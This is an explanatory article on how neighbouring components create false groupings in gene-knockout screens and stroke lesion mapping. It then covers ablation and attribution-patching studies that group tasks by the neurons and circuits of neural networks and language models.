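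The bias was also usually stronger for genes near the centromere. Lazar and colleagues proposed that a cell sometimes fails to repair the cut and loses everything from there to the telomere. Suppose an arm has 100 genes, numbered outwards from the centromere. A cut at gene 10 can remove 90 other genes, and a cut at gene 20 can remove 80, all of which are among the 90. The two knockouts will look alike whatever genes 10 and 20 do. A cut at gene 95 can remove only five others, so the resulting knockout has less in common with the rest.

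The researchers looked for the missing pieces of chromosome in data from five earlier experiments that had measured RNA in single cells. A cell that has lost part of a chromosome makes less RNA from the genes in that part. The researchers recorded a loss when at least 70 per cent of the 150 genes on one side of the target appeared to be missing, provided this happened much more often with that target than with others. Two of the experiments used Cas9, and the other three used CRISPR interference, which turns a gene down without cutting the DNA.

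| Cells | Cuts DNA? | Genes targeted | Targets with loss towards telomere | Targets with loss towards centromere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | Yes | 24 | 6 | 1 |
| Melanoma | Yes | 237 | 43 | 22 |
| Retina | No | 2,066 | 42 | 48 |
| Neurons | No | 177 | 5 | 2 |
| Leukaemia (another line) | No | 78 | 2 | 1 |

With Cas9, losses towards the telomere were about twice as common as losses towards the centromere. Without cutting, losses in both directions were rare, and neither direction was significantly more common. The experiments used different kinds of cell, so they don't compare the methods under equal conditions. But the researchers also built a map from cancer-cell screens that used short RNAs to suppress genes without cutting DNA, and it showed no substantial proximity bias either.

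The bias was stronger in cancer lines that had lost *TP53*, the gene for a protein that can stop a cell dividing, or kill it, when its DNA breaks. This fits the proposed cause, since a cell that divides with a broken chromosome can lose the piece that broke off.

### How a few damaged cells change a profile

Even among the targets with a detectable loss, only 4.3 per cent of cells on average had lost the nearby DNA, and the highest figure for any target was 15.1 per cent. Such rare losses can still affect the grouping, because a gene's profile is an average over many cells and cosine similarity ignores the profile's overall size.

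Suppose losing the end of an arm raises two measured features of a cell by 100 and 50 units. If 4 per cent of the cells lose it, the averages rise by 4 and 2. Apart from noise, two genes on that arm that do nothing in these cells will both have the row (4, 2), so their cosine will be 1. If a third gene on the arm has a real effect that raises the second feature by 40, its row becomes (4, 42) instead of (0, 40), which hardly changes its direction. The false matches therefore mostly involve genes with weak effects, including many of the poorly understood genes that researchers hope to identify with these maps.

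The cancer-cell screens behind co-essentiality networks have the same problem. Lazar and colleagues examined shinyDepMap, an earlier clustering of genes from those screens, and found that its clusters linked far more genes on the same chromosome arm than databases of pathways and complexes do.

A gene can appear to matter even when the cell hardly uses it. *EPAS1* drives tumour growth in kidney cancer. Four genes on the centromere side of it looked especially important to kidney-cancer cells, although the cells barely expressed them. This is probably because cutting any of the four occasionally removes *EPAS1* as well.

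### Subtracting the average of an arm

Unexpressed genes can also be used to correct the bias. Knocking one out should do nothing, so whatever the profiles of many unexpressed genes on an arm share probably comes from the cutting. Lazar and colleagues averaged those profiles for each arm and subtracted the average from the profile of every gene on that arm. In the example with two features, subtracting the average of (4, 2) turns (4, 2) into (0, 0) and (4, 42) into (0, 40).

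Subtracting the arm's average assumes that the damage is the same all along the arm, but it is usually greater near the centromere. Suppose one inactive gene near the centromere has the row (8, 4) and another near the telomere has (0, 0). Subtracting their average of (4, 2) leaves (4, 2) and (−4, −2), so the two genes look like perfect opposites. The correction still greatly reduced the overall bias in both sets of images and lowered the bias on most individual arms.

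The researchers then checked whether the correction had also removed real relationships. They took the 5 per cent of gene pairs with the most similar profiles and the 5 per cent with the most opposite ones, and counted how many known relationships were among them. By chance, these pairs would include 10 per cent of the known relationships. After the correction, the overall share stayed the same or rose. It fell for pairs on the same chromosome arm but rose for pairs on different arms, which make up about 96 per cent of the known relationships in the three databases used.

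The fall within arms may mean that some true pairs had scored well before the correction only because they were neighbours, in which case losing them makes the score more accurate. Or the correction may have removed some genuine similarity between neighbours. Lazar and colleagues emphasise that the bias can distort such scores, but the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. A map of the same cells made without cutting DNA would be a better test. Outsiders can't fully check the vein-cell map, because Recursion has withheld the identities of most of the genes for commercial reasons. The bone-cancer images and the cancer-cell screens are public.

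### Extra copies of DNA

Cancer cells often have extra copies of a stretch of DNA, and Cas9 cuts all of them. Many cuts can stop a cell dividing or kill it, whatever the targeted gene does. Vinceti, Iannuzzi and colleagues (2024) note in *A benchmark of computational methods for correcting biases* that cutting extra copies of DNA between genes has the same effect. If several cell lines have extra copies of the same stretch, every gene in it will appear more important in those lines, and the genes will form a cluster.

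Kim and colleagues identified their 30 artefact clusters by comparing knockout effects with each gene's copy number and expression. In those clusters, which contain 270 genes, the effects followed copy number but not expression.

Another 11 clusters, with 56 genes, followed both copy number and expression. They included clusters around *KRAS* and *ERBB2*, whose extra copies help drive some cancers, so discarding every cluster that followed copy number would have removed real findings. But a cell may also express an extra copy of a neighbouring gene that it doesn't need, so a cluster that follows both can still include genes only because of their position.

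Lost chromosome ends and extra copies both make neighbouring genes look alike, so Lazar and colleagues tried to separate their effects. For each of 741 pairs of chromosome arms, they kept only the cancer lines with almost no copy-number changes on either arm. The bias fell, partly because they were using fewer cell lines, but genes on the same arm still tended to look more alike in every case. The bias was lower still in the screens that suppressed genes without cutting, even though the researchers had kept lines with extra copies. Copy number therefore accounts for only some of the bias.

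### Choosing a correction

Vinceti and colleagues compared eight correction methods on screens of 956 cancer lines from one project and 249 from another. The methods rely on different information:

- CRISPRcleanR looks for stretches of neighbouring genes with suspiciously similar effects and shifts their scores towards zero. It needs only the screen itself.
- Chronos models how the population of cells grows after the knockouts, then removes the part of each effect that copy number predicts.
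- AC-Chronos adds a step that adjusts each arm in a screen until its median effect matches the median for that arm across all the screens.
- The method that Lazar and colleagues introduced needs to know which genes the cells don't express.

Vinceti and colleagues recommend AC-Chronos for removing both biases when researchers have many screens and know the copy numbers, and CRISPRcleanR for a single screen or when copy numbers are missing. Chronos and AC-Chronos were also better at preserving the difference between known essential and nonessential genes. But the ranking depends on the test. When the test was how far the scores of unexpressed genes still deviated from zero as copy number rose, the remaining error in the larger project was 0.14 for a method called GAM, 0.31 for CRISPRcleanR and 0.79 for AC-Chronos.

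Members of the team had helped to develop both recommended tools, so an independent comparison would be useful. The tests measured remaining bias and the detection of genes that cancer cells need, and a method could do well on both without putting more genes in the right clusters.

The Cancer Dependency Map, the main public collection of such screens, has used the AC-Chronos correction since its second release of 2023. Lazar and colleagues had earlier listed nine barely expressed genes, including the four near *EPAS1*, that appeared to matter in one type of cancer because of a neighbour. In the corrected release, six of the nine no longer appeared to matter. The other three still did, so a researcher who finds an unexpected gene in a cluster needs to check the genes beyond it on the chromosome arm.

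### Neighbouring genes in yeast

Yeast geneticists had a smaller version of this problem before CRISPR. To delete a gene, they usually replace it with one that makes the cell resistant to a drug, so that only the mutants survive the drug. The replacement can disturb the gene next door. Ben-Shitrit, Yosef and colleagues (2012), in *Systematic identification of gene annotation errors*, used a network of genes to predict where this had happened, and estimated the effect at 7 to 15 per cent in each of four datasets. They checked predictions by complementation, which means adding a working copy of a gene to the mutant. If a copy of the neighbour corrects the defect and a copy of the deleted gene does not, the disturbed neighbour caused it.

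These errors carry over into double-mutant maps. According to *Systematic identification and correction of annotation errors in the genetic interaction map*, more than 10 per cent of about 90,000 negative interactions had been assigned to the wrong gene for this reason.

Screens of the yeast deletion collection wrongly grouped *SNO1* with the genes that cells need to divide their chromosomes accurately. Gordon, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *A case of convergent-gene interference in the budding yeast knockout library*, found that losing the Sno1 protein did not cause the errors in chromosome division. As with the fly gene *Ten-m*, the defect was real but came from a different gene. The deletion had disturbed the messenger RNA of the neighbouring gene, *CTF13*, which cells need to build the structure that attaches chromosomes to the machinery that pulls them apart.

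The deleted stretch may not be a working gene. *TheCellMap.org* includes "dubious" genes, which probably don't encode a protein. Many overlap a real gene, so deleting the dubious gene also removes part of the real one, and the two deletions often give similar profiles. These profiles remain in the database because they are useful as controls. If deleting a dubious gene gives the profile of the gene it overlaps, the screen has detected the damage correctly.

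A more direct check is to delete the neighbours. *Using genetic buffering relationships identified in fission yeast* describes this for two genes, *fft3* and *ypa1*, that interacted negatively with *tsc1* and *tsc2*. Deleting three adjacent genes did not reproduce the interactions, so the loss of any one of those neighbours was not the cause. The researchers could not test a fourth neighbour, *trm7*, in this way because it is essential.

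A yeast deletion usually disturbs only the genes next to it, so it can add a wrong member to a cluster but is unlikely to create a large false cluster. Losing a chromosome end can falsely link hundreds of genes. A simple precaution in both cases is to check where a cluster's genes lie on the chromosomes, but removing every neighbour would also discard some genes that do work together.

### A test in fruit flies

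Port, Buhmann and colleagues (2026), in *Improved in vivo gene knockout with high specificity using multiplexed Cas12a sgRNAs*, tested for proximity effects in *Drosophila*. They knocked out 387 genes in the developing wing using Cas12a, a different cutting enzyme, which they directed to four places in each gene. The effect on wing size had no relation to a gene's position on its chromosome, even though more cuts might have been expected to cause more collateral damage.

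They then looked at genes that lie very close together. In ten pairs, one gene had a well-known role in the wing, and the other was a little-studied gene on its centromere side. The distance between the two ranged from zero, for genes that overlapped, to 82,000 DNA letters. Knocking out the known gene always shrank the wing severely, and often caused a more specific fault, such as missing veins. Knocking out its neighbour had little or no effect on size and never caused the specific fault.

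The researchers found one exception among the genes that lie near others controlling colour or bristles. Knocking out *GstO3* gave 13 per cent of 141 flies mild defects in eye colour, similar to but weaker than the defect caused by losing the neighbouring gene *sepia*. One of the cuts in *GstO3* is only 200 DNA letters from the start of *sepia*, so it may have damaged the DNA that controls when *sepia* is active.

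Most of these tests could miss the loss of a single chromosome end, because a fly has two copies of most genes and one working copy is enough for the known genes in these pairs. Port and colleagues therefore also targeted genes beside two *Minute* genes, where losing even one copy harms the cell. They saw little or no extra cell death, and the flies survived.

They attribute this to how flies repair DNA. In a fly's body cells, the two copies of each chromosome lie side by side, so a broken copy can easily exchange material with the intact one. In human body cells, the copies usually lie apart. To test this explanation, the researchers put a fluorescent gene on one copy of a chromosome and cut the chromosome between that gene and the centromere. About as many cells gained a second copy of the gene as lost their only one, which is what an exchange would produce. If cells had simply lost the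 broken end, some would have lost the gene but none would have gained a second copy.

This is good evidence that large losses are uncommon in fly wings. But wing size is a much cruder measurement than a photograph described by hundreds of numbers, and a loss in 4 per cent of cells would probably not change it noticeably. Unlike Lazar and colleagues, Port and colleagues didn't calculate whether neighbours had similar profiles across many tests. Because they changed both the enzyme and the animal, their result doesn't show that Cas12a would avoid the problem in human cells.

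### Strokes follow the arteries

Brain researchers have less control over which parts are damaged. Most strokes occur when a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain, and the areas that depend on that artery are damaged together. According to the guide *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, the most popular way to map a function is to divide the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and test separately at each voxel whether patients with damage there are more likely to have a deficit.

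Testing each voxel separately can put a function in the wrong place. Suppose a function depends on area A and fails if either half of A is damaged. Area B plays no part in it but lies closer to the artery. Consider these 44 invented patients:

| Damage | Patients | Deficit? |
|---|---|---|
| B and the left half of A | 10 | Yes |
| B and the right half of A | 10 | Yes |
| B only | 4 | No |
| Neither A nor B | 20 | No |

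The correlation with the deficit is 0.83 for damage to B, but 0.59 for damage to each half of A. A researcher who tests each place separately will therefore wrongly locate the function in B. With 440 patients and the same pattern of damage, the correlations would be the same, but the researcher would be more confident in the error.

Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how large this error is with real strokes. They used brain scans from 581 stroke patients but invented the deficits, because nobody knows exactly where the real functions are. For each of 90,469 voxels, they treated every patient with damage there as having the deficit, ran the usual analysis, and measured the distance from that voxel to the centre of the region that the analysis identified.

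The average error was 15.7 millimetres, which is enough to move a function into another lobe of the brain. The errors had a consistent direction, broadly following the branches of the arteries. The average error was 15.9 millimetres in a more realistic example, where the function depended on a whole Brodmann area (a standard division of the cortex) and damage to that area caused the deficit only 90 per cent of the time. *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour* reports very similar values from a study of people with language problems after a stroke. The errors were smaller when the simulated functions followed the territories of the arteries, as one would expect if the arteries caused the displacement.

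Mah and colleagues showed how such an error could explain an old disagreement about spatial neglect, a condition in which some stroke patients fail to notice things on one side. Some evidence linked neglect to Brodmann areas 39 and 44, while another study placed it in the superior temporal gyrus. When the researchers simulated a deficit that followed damage to either area, the usual analysis placed it in the superior temporal gyrus. The reported location could therefore be an artefact, although the simulation doesn't prove that areas 39 and 44 cause neglect.

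### Considering all the areas at once

Multivariate methods analyse the whole pattern of damage in each patient instead of testing one place at a time. With the 44 invented patients, such a method could find that damage to either half of A predicts the deficit perfectly, while damage to B gives four false alarms. This is possible only because four patients had damage to B alone. Without them, B would also predict the deficit perfectly, and no analysis of the remaining patients could show which area mattered.

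Mah and colleagues tried a multivariate method on their simulated neglect and found both of the true areas. They recommend this approach but acknowledge that it needs hundreds to thousands of patients and cannot help if an irrelevant area predicts the deficit better than the true ones do.

Researchers have disagreed about simpler remedies. In a commentary, Karnath and Smith suggested grouping voxels into larger regions before using a multivariate method. Nachev (2014), in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, replied that this hides the errors inside the regions. If a region contains both the critical tissue and the tissue that usually dies with it, the analysis can no longer separate the two. Another remedy is to adjust for stroke size, since larger strokes cause more deficits and damage more places. Nachev argued that this makes the error worse, because strokes that reach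 the cortex tend to be larger than those deep in the brain. Adjusting for size therefore biases the analysis against the cortex.

In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (2024), Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues tested these ideas on scans of the same 581 patients, with each brain divided into 41 Brodmann areas. They invented a deficit for each area, then scored how accurately each method separated the responsible area from the others. One of their multivariate methods, MAPP, trains a program to predict the deficit and measures how much worse the predictions get without information about a given area. The other, MSA, estimates how much an area adds to performance, averaged over many combinations of intact and damaged areas. Few of those combinations occur in patients, so MSA also relies on a trained program to predict the missing results.

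A single area was responsible in the first two rows, and two areas contributed equally in the last row. "All or nothing" means the researchers counted both the area and the function as either intact or lost, and "graded" means performance fell in proportion to the damage.

| Simulated function | Usual method | Usual method, adjusted for stroke size | MAPP | MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all or nothing | 48% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
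| One area, graded | 46% | 62% | 96% | 95% |
| Areas 39 and 44, graded | 29% | Not reported | 26% | 33% |

Adjusting for size helped here, contrary to Nachev's prediction, but much less than using a multivariate method did. With two graded areas, the multivariate methods were hardly more accurate than the usual one, because they also gave many uninvolved areas some responsibility. But those areas received only 10 to 20 per cent of the total responsibility under the multivariate methods, compared with 89 per cent under the usual one. A researcher using a multivariate method might therefore still find the right two areas by looking only for the strongest.

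Other features of the test favoured the multivariate methods. The researchers trained them in two or three ways and kept the most accurate results, which nobody could do with real patients because the right answer is unknown. The simulated functions also had the same boundaries as the 41 areas in the analysis. Nachev co-wrote this study, but his objection to large regions applies to it too.

Earlier comparisons had mixed results. Zavaglia and colleagues cite a study by Pustina and colleagues that found a multivariate method consistently more accurate, and one by Ivanova and colleagues that compared eight multivariate methods with five ordinary ones and found none clearly best. Sperber and colleagues found that another multivariate method still shifted the mapped locations of functions along the blood vessels. Analysing the areas together can reduce the error, but how much depends on the method,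 the function and whether enough patients have damage to one area without the other.

### Deficits that occur together

The same problem affects attempts to group the deficits. Corbetta and colleagues reported in 2015 that a few clusters of deficits, each covering several abilities, described much of the impairment after a stroke. *A low-dimensional structure of neurological impairment in stroke*, a later study of patients from Padua and St. Louis, found three main patterns that together accounted for about half of the variation between patients. In Padua, the same three patterns appeared whether the analysis used the first 100 patients or all 180.

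This stability makes it unlikely that the patterns arose by chance. But it doesn't show that the abilities in each pattern depend on a shared mechanism, because the layout of the arteries is much the same in everyone and would also produce stable patterns. The three patterns also leave out about half of the variation between patients.

*Behavioral Clusters and Lesion Distributions in Ischemic Stroke* describes a finer grouping, in which one cluster combines weakness of the face and arms, slurred speech and loss of sensation. Damage in these patients centred on deep structures including the internal capsule, a narrow band of nerve fibres. Fibres for movement and sensation run close together there, so one small stroke can interrupt both. The cluster can help a doctor work out where a stroke occurred, even though feeling a touch and moving an arm are different functions.

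A patient who has lost only one of two abilities is more informative on this point than many patients who have lost both. Mah and colleagues therefore suggest using small lesions that don't overlap, but these are uncommon and tend to occur in particular parts of the brain.

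## Neural networks grouped by what each ablation breaks

A researcher can overwrite one neuron in an artificial network without touching its neighbours, whereas a stroke can damage two areas of the brain at once because the same artery supplies both. The researcher can also restore the network exactly and run it again on the same inputs. They still have to choose which components to ablate, which tests to run and how to measure the loss. A language model can have millions of neurons, too many to ablate one at a time on every task, so the larger studies estimate the effect of each ablation and carry out only some of them.

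### A robot, digits and clothes

Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, studied a network that guides a metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. The network receives an image and outputs a forward movement, a sideways movement and a rotation. They trained it from scratch five times, divided the neurons of its second-to-last layer into ten groups, and silenced one group at a time. Each time, they recorded the sideways movement and the rotation for 24 images, leaving out the forward movement because it hardly varied. This gave 50 rows of 48 numbers, one row for each group in each training run.

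They clustered the rows with k-means. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the rows, assigns each row to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its rows, and repeats the last two steps. They chose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which compares a row's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the next nearest. A score of 1 means the clusters are cleanly separated, and 0 means they touch. Six clusters scored best, at 0.309, and they inferred that the neurons have six loosely defined roles. For two of the types, for example, removing groups of neurons shifted the robot strongly to the right.

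A score of 0.309 is low, and the table held less information than 48 columns could. Each ablation shifted the movement in one direction whatever the image, so the columns largely repeated two measurements 24 times. The researchers concede that the groups of neurons were also arbitrary. Every neuron in this layer receives input from the whole previous layer, so the order of the neurons has no meaning and a group of neighbours is just a sample of the layer.

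All six clusters contained groups from at least four of the five trainings, and half contained groups from all five. Lillian and colleagues take this as a sign that each training produces regions with the same functions. But a cluster contained groups from about 4.5 trainings on average, compared with the 4.2 expected if the ten groups from each training had fallen at random into six equally likely clusters.

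Two of the same researchers later measured how much accuracy networks lost on each class of image. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained one network design separately on pictures of handwritten digits, Japanese characters and clothes, with ten classes in each collection. When they removed a random half of the units in a layer, and averaged over 100 such removals, accuracy fell far more on some classes than on others. The digit network lost the most accuracy on 7 and the least on 3. In the character network, an ablation in the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points on one class and 0.4 on another.

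They also ablated units one by one and scored how far each unit's effect was limited to one class:

selectivity = (largest loss − average other loss) / (largest loss + average other loss)

If removing a unit causes a loss of 4 points on trousers and 1 point on the average other class, its selectivity is 3/5, or 0.6. Losses of 0.04 and 0.01 points also give 0.6, so this score, like cosine similarity, can make a negligible effect look as specific as a large one.

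Meyes and colleagues mapped units by how similar their activity was, rather than grouping them by these losses, and then coloured each unit by its selectivity. In the network for clothes, the map showed different patterns for the units most active for trousers, those whose activity was most specific to trousers, and those whose removal mainly harmed recognition of trousers. The study therefore supports the claim that activity and ablation give different groupings more strongly than it supports either grouping. Meyes and colleagues caution that removing a single unit cannot show whether it matters by itself or only lies on an important path through the network.

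### What counts as a similar effect

Lange and colleagues, who compared upstream and downstream scores, measured this disagreement instead of judging it by eye. How they define their scores affects which neurons are grouped together.

Let hᵢ be the activation of neuron i, x the brightness of a pixel, y one of the network's ten outputs, and L the loss, the error that training reduces. A derivative such as ∂y/∂hᵢ is the rate at which y changes when hᵢ changes slightly. Each measure averages one of these quantities over the test images and then drops the sign:

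| Measure for neurons i and j | Quantity averaged | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | (hᵢ − mean of hᵢ)(hⱼ − mean of hⱼ) | Upstream |
| Input sensitivity | (∂hᵢ/∂x)(∂hⱼ/∂x), summed over pixels | Upstream |
| Output sensitivity | (∂y/∂hᵢ)(∂y/∂hⱼ), summed over outputs | Downstream |
| Loss Hessian | ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ | Downstream |

Lange and colleagues used each measure in its raw form and in a normalised form, S_ij / √(S_ii × S_jj), which makes eight.

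Dropping the sign can put neurons with opposite effects in the same group. Suppose a small increase in one neuron raises the score for "3" by 2 and lowers the score for "8" by 1, while the same increase in another neuron lowers "3" by 2 and raises "8" by 1. Their output sensitivity is 2 × (−2) + (−1) × 1 = −5, which becomes 5 without the sign, so the two neurons look very similar. Most of the gene networks described above would have kept such opposites apart, as with *TP53* and *MDM2*.

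The loss Hessian is the measure closest to a genetic interaction. Silencing neurons i and j together changes the loss by roughly the sum of their separate effects plus hᵢhⱼ × ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ. A geneticist using the additive rule would call the last term the interaction. But the approximation is good only for small changes, and the Hessian measure leaves out the activations hᵢ and hⱼ, so it can link two neurons that are almost always silent.

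The upstream measures agreed with one another only after training, but much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in networks with random weights. Finding the same clusters with two downstream measures is therefore poor evidence that the network learned those clusters.

### Estimating a million ablations

Derivatives also make it possible to study language models at a much larger scale. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They examined the neurons in the models' feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. The smallest model has about 1.3 million such neurons, so swapping them one at a time would take about 1.3 million runs for each problem.

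They used attribution patching, which needs two runs and one calculation of derivatives. It starts from a pair of nearly identical inputs with different right answers, such as "The keys on the table" (followed by "are") and "The key on the table" (followed by "is"). Let z be a neuron's activation and m the model's preference for the first answer over the second. The neuron's score is then

attribution = (z on the original input − z on the alternative input) × ∂m/∂z

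The first factor is large if the neuron responds to the difference between the inputs. The second is large if the answer depends on the neuron. The score is high only if both are large, so a neuron that detects the plural but doesn't influence the verb scores near zero.

The product estimates how much m would fall under a counterfactual ablation, which replaces the neuron's original activation with its alternative one. If the activation would drop from 3 to 1 and the slope is 0.2, the estimated fall is 0.4. This assumes that the slope is constant. If the slope rises to 1 once the activation is below 2, the true fall is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, three times the estimate. Because of such errors, Han and colleagues followed the estimates with real ablations.

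### Forty-six tasks in four domains

They assembled 46 tasks and assigned each to one of four domains, which correspond to networks that neuroscientists have described in the human brain:

- Eight language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word.
- Twenty formal reasoning tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code.
- Nine physical reasoning tasks, such as predicting whether an object will float or sink.
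- Nine social reasoning tasks, such as inferring what someone feels after losing a competition.

Han and colleagues dropped a task for any model that solved both versions of a problem less than 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. For each remaining task, they listed the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one.

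This overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks from the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. With 2,000 neurons per task, these figures correspond to about 457 and 117 shared neurons. Two random lists of that size would share about two neurons, so even tasks from different domains have far more in common than chance would produce.

Han and colleagues then linked each task to the five tasks it overlapped with most, built a tree from these links by average linkage, and cut the tree into four clusters. The adjusted Rand index between these clusters and the four domains was 0.78.

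For the real ablations, they took the top neurons of one task and replaced their activations while the model performed another task, for all 2,070 combinations. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. Both kinds of ablation removed the same number of neurons, so the amount of damage doesn't explain the difference, which appeared in each of the six models.

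The domains differed considerably:

| Domain whose neurons were ablated | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on the domain's other tasks (points) | Loss on other domains' tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

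The evidence is clearest for language. Ablating its neurons substantially harmed performance on language tasks and had almost no effect on other tasks, while ablating the neurons of other domains lowered language scores by only 0.4 points. Together, these results are a double dissociation between language and the three kinds of reasoning, based on thousands of problems instead of two patients.

The evidence for a module is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating its neurons harmed social tasks four times as much as other tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Social tasks lost 7.9 points from ablating social neurons and 3.7 points from ablating the neurons of other domains, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.146). The overlap among social tasks was significant, and the ablation effects point in the same direction, so it is plausible that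 there is a real but small effect, which a study with nine tasks could easily miss.

The overall averages also depend heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations, or about two-thirds. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within domains would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9, which is still many times the loss across domains. The adjusted Rand index also counts pairs, so its value of 0.78 mostly reflects how well the clustering kept the formal tasks together.

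### How large is a module?

Han and colleagues clustered the tasks, which correspond to the columns of the worked table, rather than the neurons. They found that tasks in one domain depend on some of the same neurons, but this does not establish which neurons make up a language module or a social module. With an overlap of 12.9 per cent, most of a task's important neurons are not among those important for a typical other task in the same domain.

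One could try to build such a list from the neurons that matter for most tasks in a domain, but the result would depend on how many neurons were included. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with shorter and longer lists. The table below shows overlaps averaged over all six models and losses from one of them, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons counted as important | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Loss within domains (points) | Loss on other domains (points) |
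|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The overlap ratio falls from 4.3 at the top 0.1 per cent to 1.4 at the top 5 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that the specialised neurons are concentrated at the top of the ranking, and note that longer lists drawn from the same pool must overlap more in any case. Both points are fair, but a module is supposed to carry out a function, and the neurons behind a task look less separable as more of them are included. In this model, removing the top 0.1 per cent causes a loss of only 18 points, and removing enough neurons to cause a loss of 43 points also takes nearly 17 points off tasks in other domains.

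In a free-text demonstration using the long lists, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they silenced the top language neurons, the answer had grammatical errors but the physics was right. When they silenced the top physical reasoning neurons instead, the sentences were well formed but the physics was wrong. This evidence comes from a single question.

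### Shared wording as a rival explanation

Tasks in one domain also resemble one another on the surface. Social tasks mention people and feelings, while physical tasks mention objects and materials. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are four kinds of calculation, each written once in digits and once in words. Seven of the nine physical tasks give two solved examples and then a question. Three of the social tasks also give two solved examples, which may be one reason the physical domain overlaps most with the others.

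To test whether wording alone could produce the four groups, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks again by the similarity of their prompts, measured in four ways:

| Basis for clustering the tasks | Agreement with the four domains (ARI) |
|---|---|
| Important neurons | 0.78 |
| Meaning of whole sentences (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Average meaning of words (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Shared vocabulary (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
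| Qwen2.5-32B's own initial representation of the words | 0.04 |

Wording therefore recovers some of the structure, but much less than the neurons do. In a second analysis, the researchers found that two tasks from one domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicts, whichever of the four measures of similarity they used. The extra overlap was between 0.38 and 0.47 standard deviations after adjusting for vocabulary, average word meaning or the model's initial representation, but only 0.14 after adjusting for the meaning of whole sentences. Since that was the best measure of meaning, a better one might shrink the extra overlap further.

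The other control was GPT-2, a much smaller model that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. On the reasoning tasks, it mostly gave the same answer to both versions of a problem. In GPT-2, tasks within a domain overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks across domains, and the ratio fell to 1.6 when the researchers left out language. GPT-2 received the same texts, so it should have shown all four domains if the texts alone produced the grouping.

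This is good evidence that the grouping requires a model able to do the tasks, but it doesn't establish which part of doing them is responsible. Attribution patching measures each neuron's influence on the choice between two answers, and answers are also alike within a domain. The arithmetic tasks end in numbers, and so do several of the code tasks. A neuron that helps to choose between numbers could appear on many formal lists without doing any reasoning. The comparison with GPT-2 doesn't rule this out, because a model that gives the same answer to both versions hardly uses such neurons. The four comparisons of wording don't either, because they covered only the questions. A direct test would be to make the model answer arithmetic and physical questions with the same two words.

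Han and colleagues conclude that brains and language models arrived at the same division independently, and that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. Some neuroscientists have proposed that the brain specialises to save energy, but the models have no need to save energy, so this can't explain their specialisation. However, the models aren't a fully independent case, because they learned from text that people wrote, and people tend to write about arithmetic, grammar and feelings in different places and with different words. The match with the brain also rests partly on assumption. Neuroscientists have never tested many of the 46 tasks on people in a scanner, so Han and colleagues assigned those tasks to brain networks according to what each network generally does.

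### Whole circuits instead of top neurons

A closely related study found much less separation. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared five tasks about the form of language with five about its use. The tasks about form included verb agreement and the plurals of invented words. Those about use included naming a country's capital, tracking which object is in which box, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year. They studied five models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters.

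For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that can do the task while the rest of the model receives misleading input. They estimated the importance of each connection with a refined form of attribution patching that measures the slope at several points between the two inputs, which reduces the error from a changing slope. Then they added connections in order of importance until the circuit was faithful enough:

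faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m of the fully misled model) / (m of the intact model − m of the fully misled model)

Here m is again the preference for the right answer. If the intact model scores 4 and the fully misled model scores −4, a circuit that scores 2.8 has a faithfulness of 6.8/8, or 85 per cent. This was the threshold. This test is stricter than collecting harmful ablations, because the circuit must do most of the task by itself.

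The circuits overlapped little. The median overlap was 0.15 between two tasks about form, and 0.11 both between two tasks about use and between tasks of different kinds. Nearly all of these overlaps were larger than random circuits would have, but when Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by overlap, the clusters did not follow the division between form and use.

These overlap figures depend partly on circuit size. The circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71 per cent of the model's connections on average, and the circuit for the colours of objects contained 3.00 per cent. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.71/3.00, or 0.24.

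Hanna and colleagues therefore also ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits did better on other tasks of the same kind, whether about form or use, than on tasks of the other kind. So the circuits fall partly into two groups by what they can do, but hardly by which connections they contain. This could happen if, for example, two circuits used different connections that carry much the same information.

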